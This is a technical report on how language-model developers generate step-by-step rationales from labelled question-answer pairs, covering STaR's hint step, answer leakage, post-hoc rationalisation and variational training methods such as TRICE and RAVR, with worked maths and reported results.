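# Generating chain-of-thought rationales from labelled examples without leaking the label

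## Labelled examples, missing reasoning and a teacher that sees the answer

Generating rationales from labelled examples is a way to make training data for language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A labelled example is a question together with the answer that a dataset records as correct, which is called the label or gold answer. Many datasets leave out the steps that lead from the question to the answer. Developers who want a model to work its way to answers need those steps too, and they often have a language model write them. The step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer is called a rationale, a chain of thought, a chain or a trace.

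A model that writes rationales from the question alone may never reach the right answer. If it is also given the label, it will usually reach that answer, but the rationale may only justify an answer that was fixed from the start. Such rationales are poor training data for a model that will later have to find answers without labels.

### Why the answers come without reasoning

Answers are easy to record and check. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, has 9,741 training questions, each labelled with one of five options. MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, has 182,822. Exam setters must decide which option is correct in order to mark the papers, but they don't have to write down the reasoning that leads to it.

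Verified question-answer pairs are plentiful but derivations are scarce, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic study of language models, estimates that a qualified person needs about an hour, and about $50, to solve five problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. At that rate, paying people to solve 100,000 problems would cost $1 million, before paying them to write clear explanations. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a project on recovering formulas from pictures of physical fields, curated careful reasoning for only 1,500 of its 15,000 examples. It then prompted models to imitate those 1,500 for further examples, but the results contained invented cues, inconsistent logic and gaps that were hard to filter out.

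Besides being expensive, human-written rationales may be less effective training data than machine-written ones. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked experienced competition mathematicians to write out their thinking on 50 problems in great detail. A model trained on these solutions got 5.5% of a hard competition set right. The same model, trained instead on 50 rationales from an existing reasoning model, got 19.3%. People, like models, can reason backwards from a known answer. The researchers noticed that people usually write up a solution after they have solved the problem, so conclusions appear before the steps that support them. Rewriting the solutions in the order of discovery did not improve the score (4.5%). The researchers suspect that the mixture of personal styles was partly to blame, but 50 problems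 are too few to settle it.

### Training on a teacher's rationales

The model that writes rationales for training is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. They can be the same model, in which case it trains on its own output. The method is supervised fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on chosen pairs of input and output. Here the input is the question, and the output is the rationale followed by the answer. Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, a report on a model for India's engineering entrance exam, give the quantity that training drives down. For one example it is

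$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target text, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to that token. Training nudges the weights until the target text becomes more probable. Nothing in the sum depends on whether a step follows from the step before it. A number that the teacher calculated and a number that it made up to fit count exactly alike.

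Rationales are useful training targets. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) trained one copy of a nine-billion-parameter student on a large teacher's full rationales and another on the answers alone. With a light form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, the student trained on rationales scored 86.2% across their tests, compared with 78.1% for the answer-only student. When they trained all the weights, the scores were 86.6% and 55.0%, and the answer-only student almost never stopped writing before it hit the length limit.

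In the usual setup, the student's input never contains the label, even when the teacher's did. The student must therefore learn to produce, from the question alone, a rationale that the teacher may have written using the label.

### Two routes to a rationale

A rationale is answer-blind if the teacher wrote it from the question alone. The teacher makes one or more attempts at each question, and a program compares each final answer with the label and keeps the attempts that match. This rule is called the correctness filter, and the whole procedure is called rejection sampling. The procedure uses the label only after the teacher has finished writing. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) is an early example and shows that variety among the accepted solutions can be a side benefit. The accepted solutions to one problem all ended at 10 but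 used different equations, some in one step and some in two.

An answer-conditioned rationale is one that a model writes when the prompt gives it both the question and the label and asks for reasoning that reaches the label. Peng and colleagues call this reverse chain-of-thought generation. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common fix for cases where sampling fails. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which made the approach well known, shows the model the label only for questions it has just got wrong. *STaR* calls this rationalization, and this report calls it the rationalisation step.

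Hard questions are the main reason to show the label. Rastogi and colleagues let their teacher make four attempts at each of about 130,000 exam questions. On 67,247 of them all four attempts were right. On 31,470, nearly a quarter, none was, and the filter had nothing to keep. Those are presumably the questions from which a student has most to learn. (The Aryabhata team held them back for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and needs no written rationale to copy.)

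More attempts help, but hard questions can need a great many. If the teacher solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. For a question with a 1% success rate, four attempts all fail 96% of the time, and a hundred all fail 37% of the time. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes putting hard questions through rounds of 2, 10 and then 100 samples. Attempts also tend to be longer on harder questions: Griot and colleagues' main teacher averaged 1,750 characters on easy arithmetic and 18,734 on graduate-level science. The method in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) goes back to an uncertain step in a rejected attempt and branches off from there. For the same number of finished attempts, it finds an accepted rationale for up to twice as many problems. Some questions will still yield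 none, whereas putting the label in the prompt should produce a usable text after an attempt or two.

A strong model's answer may also be available without the reasoning behind it. During the work on *Hidden in Plain Sight*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often returned a brief summary instead of full reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek prompted Anthropic's Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a completed response.

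### One question, two rationales

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? The label is 47. An answer-blind rationale might run like this:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. But 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 are multiples of both, so 6 numbers have been counted twice. 53 − 6 = 47.

And an answer-conditioned one like this:

> The answer is 47. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 33 + 20 = 53. We take off 6, because that leaves 47.

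Both texts end at 47, so both pass the correctness filter, and all their arithmetic is right. The answer-blind text gets the 6 by counting the multiples of 15, while the answer-conditioned text gets it by subtracting 47 from 53, which requires already knowing the answer. For the same count from 1 to 200, counting the multiples of 15 gives 66 + 40 − 13 = 93. The other method reaches 106 but gives no way to find the number to subtract without the answer. This is post-hoc rationalisation, which means reasoning that justifies an answer already fixed instead of deriving it.

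The filter checks only the last line, so it detects none of this. Some evidence suggests that filtering matters less than its wide use implies, even for ordinary answer-blind data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers while building a large reasoning dataset, and none improved the student significantly. In Du and colleagues' small experiment, training on 50 rationales with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on 50 with right ones.

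The answer-conditioned rationale above has two faults, and they are separable. One is explicit leakage: the text states the label early, or says or hints that someone supplied it. "The answer is 47" at the top is explicit leakage, and so is "because that leaves 47". The other is answer dependence: the label has steered the reasoning, whether or not the text shows it. An editor could remove the leakage in a minute:

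> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. Taking off 6 for the overlap gives 47.

This now reads like a terse, correct solution, and it is one if the teacher got the 6 by counting multiples of 15. But if the teacher got it by working back from 47, the solution depends on the answer as much as before, and the dependence is no longer visible. Peng and colleagues make the more general point that even when a trace contains none of the answer's words, the answer can still narrow the choice of what comes next at every step.

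Giving the teacher a wrong label can expose the dependence. If the teacher is told that the answer is 48, a rationale built backwards from that answer will subtract 5 "for the overlap", while a real count of the multiples of 15 will still give 6. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports such a test. Teachers with an answer in their context ended on a planted wrong answer roughly four to five times as often as teachers that worked from a tuned prompt instead. In one case, the correct option was C and the planted one was A, and the teacher argued for A and ruled out B, C and D.

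A rationale can also show signs of leakage when the model that wrote it never saw the label. Lee and colleagues measure the answer-first rate, the share of rationales that state the gold answer in the first 20% of the reasoning. The rate was 47.4% for their answer-conditioned rationales and 26.6% for their answer-blind ones. A model can find the answer quickly and spend the rest of the text checking it, so an early answer is grounds for suspicion but not proof of leakage.

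Reasoning can depend on the answer and still be sound. Suppose a teacher adds 33 and 20, is about to stop at 53, and rechecks the sum only because the label is 47. It then finds the six multiples of 15 and writes them down. This rationale is answer-dependent because the teacher would not have produced it without the label, but a student could take each step unaided. Such cases give some hope that showing the label is useful, though we need experiments to find out how often they occur.

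The most direct experiment trains two students, one on answer-blind and one on answer-conditioned rationales for the same questions, and compares them:

$$\text{leakage penalty} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{answer-blind}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{answer-conditioned}}$$

A positive figure means that showing the teacher the label made the student worse, as Lee and colleagues found in mathematics and code.

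Developers who show the teacher the label anyway often try to fix the rationales by changing the prompt. A suppression prompt tells the teacher not to reveal or hint at the answer. Peng and colleagues' version is "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end." A role-play prompt tells the teacher to act as someone who does not know the answer, such as a candidate sitting the exam, although the label is still in the input. In the divisibility example, either instruction could easily remove the opening "The answer is 47", but neither requires the teacher to count the multiples of 15.

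## How STaR uses the label as a hint

In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the same model is both teacher and student. Zelikman and colleagues use the label twice, once in the correctness filter and once as a hint.

### One round of the loop

STaR needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with labels, and about ten worked examples that do include a rationale. One round runs like this:

1. The model attempts every question. Its prompt opens with the worked examples, which the model tends to imitate (few-shot prompting), and ends with the new question.
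2. The attempts go through the correctness filter.
3. On each question that it got wrong, the model makes a second attempt with the label marked in the prompt. This is the rationalisation step.
4. The filter runs again, because a model can miss the right answer even when the prompt points to it.
5. Each surviving rationale goes into the training set next to the plain question. The hint stays out, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".
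6. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the unaided and the hinted rationales together.

The newly trained model writes the rationales for the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Training restarts from the original weights each time to avoid overfitting.

STaR's hint is the single word "(CORRECT)", added after the right option in the prompt. One CommonsenseQA question is "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", and the options are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The second option changes from "(b) grocery cart" in the ordinary prompt to "(b) grocery cart (CORRECT)" in the hinted one. The model then generates the rationale that the answer should be where groceries go before the checkout, and that a cart "makes the most sense for holding grocery items".

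This question is one of the worked examples, and its rationale is the same with or without the mark. This matters because GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model in these experiments, was not trained to follow instructions. The prompt contains no instruction to leave the hint unmentioned. The model continues the pattern of the worked examples, whose rationales end at the marked option and never mention the mark. In addition problems, the hint is the sum itself, which the prompt gives before the model writes its working.

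### Why a failed question teaches nothing

Zelikman and colleagues relate the loop to reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of training questions on which the model $M$ ends at the label:

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\,[R_i]$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 when the model's answer to question $i$ matches the label and 0 otherwise, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that the model might write. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

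$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[ R_i \, \nabla \log p_M(t_i \mid x_i) \right]$$

where $x_i$ is the question and $t_i$ is the text that the model writes, rationale and answer together. The bracket contains the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for that text, multiplied by $R_i$. That factor is the correctness filter. When an answer is wrong, the whole term is zero, and the failed attempt makes no text more likely or less likely.

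STaR estimates the expectation from a single attempt at each question, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A question that the model solves once in a hundred tries contributes to the full expectation, which covers every possible attempt, but it can contribute nothing to this estimate. Greedy decoding produces the same text every time from the same weights, so a failed question keeps failing until training on other questions changes the weights enough for the model to solve it. Once that stops happening, the model has no new questions to learn from.

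In the rationalisation step, the model samples rationales from $p(r \mid x, y)$, given both the question and the label, instead of from $p(r \mid x)$, given the question alone. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that this may be a better distribution to search for rationales. They also expect each hinted rationale to give a stronger training signal, at least in the first round, because the model already finds its unaided rationales highly probable and training on them changes it little. STaR then trains on the hinted rationales as if they had come from $p(r \mid x)$.

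### What the hint added for GPT-J

The arithmetic task was to add two whole numbers of up to five digits, writing out the carrying column by column. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% overall, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any working. Hints mainly sped up learning. GPT-J started below 1% on two-digit sums and reached 32% after one round with hints. With hints, it learned sums of several lengths at once instead of having to become good at one length before making progress on the next.

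Zelikman and colleagues report results with and without the rationalisation step for CommonsenseQA and for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The percentages in brackets are the share of the training set that supplied a rationale or, in the second row, an answer to train on.

| Method (GPT-J) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with rationales, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
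| Training on answers alone | 60.0% (100%) | 5.8% (100%) |
| STaR without the rationalisation step | 68.8% (69.7%) | 10.1% (25.0%) |
| STaR with the rationalisation step | 72.5% (86.7%) | 10.7% (28.7%) |

On CommonsenseQA the full method came close to the 73.0% accuracy of GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger that had trained on answers alone. In the run with hints, the model trained with STaR produced usable rationales for 78.2% of the training questions unaided and for another 8.5% with the hint. In the run without hints, it produced them for only 69.7%. The rationalisation step is meant to help the model learn to answer more questions unaided, and about half of the extra coverage came from questions it had learned to answer that way.

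The GSM8K result is much weaker evidence. Hinted rationales covered 0.5% of the training set, or about 37 questions, and the run with hints also had ten more rounds of training. The 0.6-point gain could easily come from the extra rounds.

On CommonsenseQA, the gain from rationalisation also depended on whether the worked examples stayed in the text during fine-tuning. Rationalisation added 3.7 points with the examples and 9.0 points without them (from 60.9% to 69.9%), so the hint and the worked examples seem to be partial substitutes.

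### What the hinted rationales looked like

Accuracy went up, but many of the hinted rationales were poor. Zelikman and colleagues print ten, chosen at random from those GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. Three only restate the question and give the answer. For example, when asked what would easily hide a snake, the model wrote that the answer must be something that would hide a snake, and that it is a thick forest. In another of the ten, when asked where a town's courthouse is likely to be, the model wrote about capital cities and then concluded "center of town", the marked option. The correctness filter accepts all of these rationales.

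The researchers say such arguments resemble "template-matching more than reasoning". GPT-J's unaided rationales were of similar quality at that stage, they add, so the problem is partly due to a weak model. The filter also lets bad reasoning through more easily on some tasks than on others. On addition problems, a mistake in the working nearly always produced a wrong sum, though less reliably when the prompt already contained the right one. On CommonsenseQA, a guess is right one time in five whatever the reasoning.

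The STaR paper also includes a small preference test, in which twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the one from before training, and 74% more likely to prefer it to a human-written one. However, the human explanations were weak. For example, the one for using a humidifier in a dry house was "This word was most relevant." The STaR model in this test had also trained without the rationalisation step, so the test did not evaluate hinted rationales.

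Leaving the worked examples out of the prompt after the first round reduces the compute needed for sampling, but the model then gradually gets worse at writing rationales from a hint. One remedy is to include some hinted prompts in the training data, but when the researchers did this, the model appeared to learn that the marked option is always correct. One question says that Billy bought coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and asks where he might have been. The model argued that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then gave the label, "train station", as its answer, even though its rationale did not support it.

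Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the hint can amplify bias in a dataset. If the label reflects a stereotype, the rationalisation step leads the model to argue for that label, which it might never have done without the hint.

### How capable the model has to be

STaR can only start if the model already beats chance with few-shot prompting. With GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model than GPT-J, STaR failed to start even on addition. Tasks with two possible answers are also difficult, because half of all guesses pass the filter.

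Whether STaR improves a model depends on how hard the task is for that model, not on size alone. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested STaR and several variants on two models with three billion parameters each. On GSM8K, none of the methods improved Llama 3.2 3B, but they did improve Qwen 2.5 3B, which is stronger at mathematics.

### Successors that dropped the hint

Most later self-training methods kept the correctness filter and the repeated rounds but dropped the rationalisation step. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) explain why most clearly, in *Beyond Human Data*. Their method, ReST-EM, uses repeated rounds of rejection sampling, with many random attempts at each question. They used it with Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming. In preliminary experiments, showing the model the answer led to a "substantial increase in false positive solutions",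 which have a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. They left the hint out for this reason, though their remark doesn't include the size of the increase. Lee and colleagues cite ReST-EM among the methods that reuse STaR's hint, but Singh and colleagues' own comparison table marks the hint as absent.

Zelikman and colleagues had made the same complaint about random sampling. When they used more of it in place of the hint, GPT-J produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained with neither. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because random attempts often answer a five-option question correctly by luck but rarely give the right number for a competition problem. Luck can't explain, though, why GPT-J's working on addition problems turned into nonsense under random sampling. The more likely cause there is that GPT-J was a weak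 model, whereas PaLM 2 was far stronger.

Koh and colleagues also varied their use of rationalisation by task. They kept the step for science questions, CommonsenseQA, causal reasoning and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), but switched it off for both of their mathematics datasets because it "meaningfully degrades performance".

Their results allow a rough comparison of training with and without the hint on the other four tasks. One variant of STaR made up to two attempts at each question and used the hint if the first failed. Another made five attempts and never used the hint. The variant with the hint scored 76.0% against 73.0% on CommonsenseQA, 94.2% against 80.0% on causal reasoning and 64.6% against 58.8% on language inference, and the two scored almost the same on science questions. In mathematics, where neither variant had the hint, five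 attempts did slightly better than two. This suggests that the hint helped on the other tasks, though the variants also differed in the number of attempts. All four tasks ask the model to choose from a short list, so a student can score well with rationales that explain very little.

By this time the meaning of "STaR" had begun to shift. Koh and colleagues treat it as a synonym for rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise presents STaR as sampling, filtering and training, with no hint. So when a recent model is said to "use STaR", we can't tell from that alone whether it was shown the labels.

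Researchers also still disagree about whether each round of training should restart from the original weights, as in STaR and ReST-EM, or continue from the latest ones, as in many successors. Koh and colleagues found that continuing was better on average, but across their six main datasets most of the gain came from causal reasoning, where accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. Singh and colleagues found that restarting made little difference on the training task but gave much better results on other tasks.

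### Successors that still show the label

Some later methods still use the hint when unaided attempts fail too often. *ExPO* (2025) uses it in reinforcement learning on hard mathematics. The model sees the correct answer and writes an explanation of it, which then serves as a positive example alongside the model's failed attempts. The argument for this is that the explanation often contains more correct steps than an unaided attempt and stays close to the model's usual way of writing, so training has to change the model less. *See, Think, Learn* (2025), which describes a version of STaR for models that take both images and text, warns that a model that sees the answer may write a rationale that looks correct but contains flawed reasoning.

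In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) built on Koh and colleagues' code to train a model at the security company CrowdStrike to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. At first they used the usual rationalisation step, and the model often wrote things like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious."

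The replacement prompt is much longer. It tells the model to examine particular fields of the alert, such as the command line and the process that launched it, and to cite their values. It also forbids any mention of having been told the answer. For each failed alert, the untrained base model writes three hinted rationales. A larger model then scores each from 1 to 5 on whether it reads as genuine independent analysis, and only those scoring 3 or more go into the training set. This removes explicit leakage but can't rule out answer dependence, since a model that knows the verdict can pick out the fields that support it and still cite them accurately.

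Self-training with these rationales raised test accuracy from 66.1% to 76.0%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 81.7%, and combining it with self-training reached 82.6%. These comparisons test self-training as a whole, so they don't show how much the hinted rationales contributed. Lee and colleagues tested hinted rationales directly on stronger models and found that they lowered accuracy.

In 2026 the hint also returned in a form that needs no written rationale from the teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an attempt from the question alone. The same model, with a hint in its prompt, then reads the attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training pulls the student towards them. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise at each point. Leaving out a cap on the individual terms,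 it is

$$\sum_v q(v) \, \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, $q(v)$ is the probability that the hinted model gives to $v$ after reading the attempt so far, and $p(v)$ is the student's probability at the same point. The sum is zero when the two agree. Unlike in STaR, the student trains on text that it wrote without help. But the probabilities it learns to match still come from a model that has seen the hint.

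The hint's content matters a great deal. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, attributes the harm to the kind of information the teacher receives, not to self-distillation itself. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares, across five model settings, teachers given only the final answer with teachers given a worked solution to an unrelated problem. Students did better with the unrelated solution.

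## Why knowing the answer changes the reasoning

STaR trains a model on hinted rationales as if it had written them without the hint. To see what this substitution costs, it helps to treat the rationale $r$ as a hidden variable between the question $x$ and the label $y$, since many different rationales could lead from one to the other. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, built a training method on this view. The model's chance of answering correctly is a sum over every rationale that it might write:

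$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Here $p(r \mid x)$, called the prior, is the probability that the model writes $r$ from the question alone, and $p(y \mid x, r)$ is the probability that it then gives the label as its answer.

### Two distributions with one name

With an answer-blind teacher, a rationale gets past the correctness filter if the teacher writes it and then reaches the label. Among the survivors, its share is therefore

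$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each rationale given that the answer came out right. Sampling rationales from a teacher that never sees the label, then keeping only those that reach it, draws from this posterior. The filter favours rationales that tend to lead to the label, but it can't add any that the teacher would never write unaided.

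A teacher with the label in its prompt draws rationales from a different distribution, $q(r \mid x, y)$. Bayes' rule describes a model that reasons first and answers second. The prompt reverses that order, and the model continues with whatever text tends to follow a question, an answer and a request to explain. People who already knew the answer probably wrote much of the text of that kind in its training data. $q$ also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Lee and colleagues left the label visible and changed only the instruction, most of the harm to the student disappeared.

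Papers often use the same notation for the posterior and the prompted teacher's distribution. Peng and colleagues write $P(R \mid Q, A)$ for the prompted teacher, and $p(r \mid x, y)$ also meant the prompted model in the earlier account of STaR's hinted sampling. From here on, $p(r \mid x, y)$ means only the posterior, and $q$ means a teacher that has seen the label.

### A bound with two terms

How far $q$ is from what the student needs can be worked out from the first equation. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by $q(r \mid x, y)$, and take logarithms:

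$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_r q(r \mid x, y)\, \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{q(r \mid x, y)}$$

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over $q$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, r)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(r \mid x)\big)$$

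The first term is high when the teacher's rationales lead to the label. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the teacher often writes things that the answer-blind model would rarely write. On-policy self-distillation minimises the same measure token by token, but here it applies to whole rationales. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap between the two sides is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q(r \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(r \mid x, y))$, which is zero only when $q$ equals the posterior.

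The correctness filter checks the first term. If the closing line, such as "The answer is 47", counts as part of the rationale, then $p(y \mid x, r)$ is 1 for a rationale that ends at the label and 0 for any other. Every rationale that passes the filter therefore scores $\log 1 = 0$ on this term, the best possible value. Any remaining shortfall is in the KL term, which the filter doesn't measure. In the divisibility example, a rationale that counts the multiples of 15 and one that subtracts 6 "because that leaves 47" both score 0 on the first term, but a model that doesn't yet know the answer is very unlikely to write the second.

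A rationale can have a large KL term and still be good, because the answer-blind model would rarely write an excellent derivation of a hard result. Developers show the model the label in the hope of getting such derivations.

### A worked example

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a model writes three kinds of rationale for a set of four-option questions. It may derive the answer, guess after some loosely related remarks, or assert an answer at the start and then argue for it.

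| Kind of rationale | Share when the model works unaided | How often it is right unaided | Share after the correctness filter | Share when the teacher sees the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives | 20% | 90% | 47% | 30% |
| Guesses | 79% | 25% | 52% | 20% |
| Asserts first | 1% | 25% | 1% | 50% |

Unaided, the model is right $0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.25 = 38\%$ of the time. Derivations account for 18 of those 38 percentage points, so they make up 47% of the rationales that pass the filter.

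If training changes how often a student writes each kind of rationale but not how well each kind works, a student trained on the filtered mix is right about $0.474 \times 0.90 + 0.526 \times 0.25 = 56\%$ of the time. A student trained on the answer-conditioned mix is right $0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.25 = 44.5\%$ of the time, even though every training example in both sets was correct. The answer-conditioned teacher's assertions were always right because the prompt supplied the answer. The student learns to assert answers without being given them, and those assertions are right one time in four.

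The KL term reflects the difference. If we count only the three kinds and use natural logarithms, the divergence from the model's unaided mix is 0.19 for the filtered set and 1.80 for the answer-conditioned set. The second figure is large because assertions make up half of that set but only 1% of what the model writes unaided.

The answer-conditioned student is still more accurate than the untrained model because its share of derivations rose from 20% to 30%. A model that already derived 80% of its answers would start at 77% accuracy, and copying the same mix would lower that to 44.5%, though a stronger teacher would probably also derive more often with the label in view. More than half of the filtered set consists of lucky guesses. Because derivations are right more often than guesses, another round of sampling and filtering would raise the share of derivations to 76% and the student's accuracy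 to 75%.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, prove the general result behind the 56%. Let $\mu$ be the average of $p(y \mid x, r)$ over the rationales that the model writes unaided, and $\mathrm{Var}$ its variance. Then the average over the posterior is

$$\mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\mu}$$

With the invented numbers this is $0.38 + 0.0676/0.38 = 0.558$. The variance can't be negative, so rationales from the posterior are never worse on average than unaided ones. But the proof covers only the posterior. Lin and colleagues later use the same symbol for a model prompted with the label, whose rationales aren't guaranteed to be better than unaided ones. If the prompted teacher derived only 10% of its answers, its student would score 31.5%, below its starting score.

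Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness*, but they describe their method more carefully. They say that they do not perform inference on the true posterior, and they call their prompted model an "engineering approximation".

### TRICE uses the label mainly to get started

TRICE, the method of Phan and colleagues, aims at the posterior itself. If the rationale settles the answer, the gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer is

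$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, y)\, \nabla \log p(r \mid x)$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning on rationales drawn from the posterior. The difficulty is getting them, especially for questions that the model seldom solves.

TRICE stores one rationale for each training question. The first comes from a prompt that may contain the label. Each time the question comes up again, the model writes a new rationale from the question alone. If the new one reaches the label, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays, and the model trains on it if it is correct. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by repeatedly updating a current guess. The stored rationales come closer to the posterior as updates accumulate, as long as the model does not change too fast.

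A hinted rationale stays in the training data only until the model first solves the question without the hint. This takes $1/p(y \mid x)$ attempts on average, or 100 for a question that the model solves 1% of the time. If the model never solves the question unaided, the hinted rationale is never replaced.

Storing rationales also keeps hard questions from losing their influence on training. In STaR's objective, each question's gradient is $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ multiplied by the success rate, $p(y \mid x)$. A question with a 1% success rate therefore gets one ninetieth of the weight of a question with a 90% success rate. Zhou and colleagues find the same factor in ordinary rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. TRICE's objective uses $\log p(y \mid x)$ instead, so its gradient doesn't include this factor.

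Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, training only a short learned prefix to the prompt. On 27 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE averaged 72.8%, against 64.6% for rejection sampling and 62.0% for STaR. On GSM8K it scored 74.7%, against 77.9% for rejection sampling and 53.5% for STaR. The gap between TRICE and STaR doesn't isolate the effect of the hint, because STaR also trained many times on each fixed batch of rationales and had nearly memorised them on 19 of the 27 tasks. The researchers measured answers and did not formally assess the reasoning.

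They also trained a separate model to write rationales with access to the label. At first its rationales shrank until some runs produced empty ones. More careful tuning prevented that, but the model then wrote almost exactly what an answer-blind model would have written, mistakes included, and gave the correct answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence from the answer-blind model was about 0.61 over all of the reasoning and about 42.5 over the final answer. These rationales pass the correctness filter and don't state the answer early, but their reasoning is unrelated to their conclusion.

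### Keeping the label-aware teacher in line

Variational inference approximates a distribution that is hard to sample from with an easier one, usually by maximising a bound like the one above. The variational methods of 2025 and 2026 still draw rationales from a teacher that is given the label, and they differ mainly in how they stop the teacher from exploiting it.

Zhou and colleagues retrain the teacher on rationales written by an answer-blind model, giving more weight to those that lead to correct answers more often. They do this because early experiments suggested that a teacher trained on the bound itself could collapse into shortcuts such as copying the answer into its reasoning. The teacher is given the label during this training, but the model that wrote the rationales was not. The teacher then writes eight rationales per question. Each gets a weight that rises with how probable it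 is under the answer-blind model, relative to the teacher, and with how often it leads to a correct answer.

With a four-billion-parameter student, this method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.2% for the same pipeline without the label in the teacher's prompt. This is good evidence that seeing the label can help, at least when the teacher has learned to write as if it hadn't seen it and the weights favour rationales the student could plausibly produce.

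Lin and colleagues start from a prompted teacher instead. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the answers to 50 questions that it had failed eight times each. For more than half of them, it wrote a rationale that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of any sign of having seen the answer. One question asked which renewable source runs closest to full capacity. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power because it assumed that water is always flowing. Given the answer, geothermal, it noted that hydroelectric output varies with location and season and that a geothermal plant can run continuously. A student could use those facts without knowing the answer. However, GPT-5 could judge only the text, so it couldn't rule out that the rationales depended on the answer.

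The RAVR training method rewards the teacher when its rationale makes the label more probable than the model's answer-blind rationales do. A rationale that simply states the label makes it very probable, so this reward on its own encourages leakage. The KL term and a role-play prompt counteract this. Chen and colleagues add a check in which they remove the final answer from each rationale and measure the probability that the answer-blind model assigns to the label given the rest. They say this strictly filters out rationales that rely on leakage. It should catch an answer pasted on at the end, but a rationale that opens with "The answer is 47" would still make 47 very probable after its last line was removed.

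Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* that the bound's KL term penalises the teacher for writing what the answer-blind model rarely writes, but hardly penalises it for leaving out what that model often writes. Training only on the teacher's rationales can therefore fail to change some of the student's habits, which return when it has no label. Their method draws about half the rationales with the label and half without. This even split worked better than drawing 90% with the label, which worked better than drawing 10% with it.

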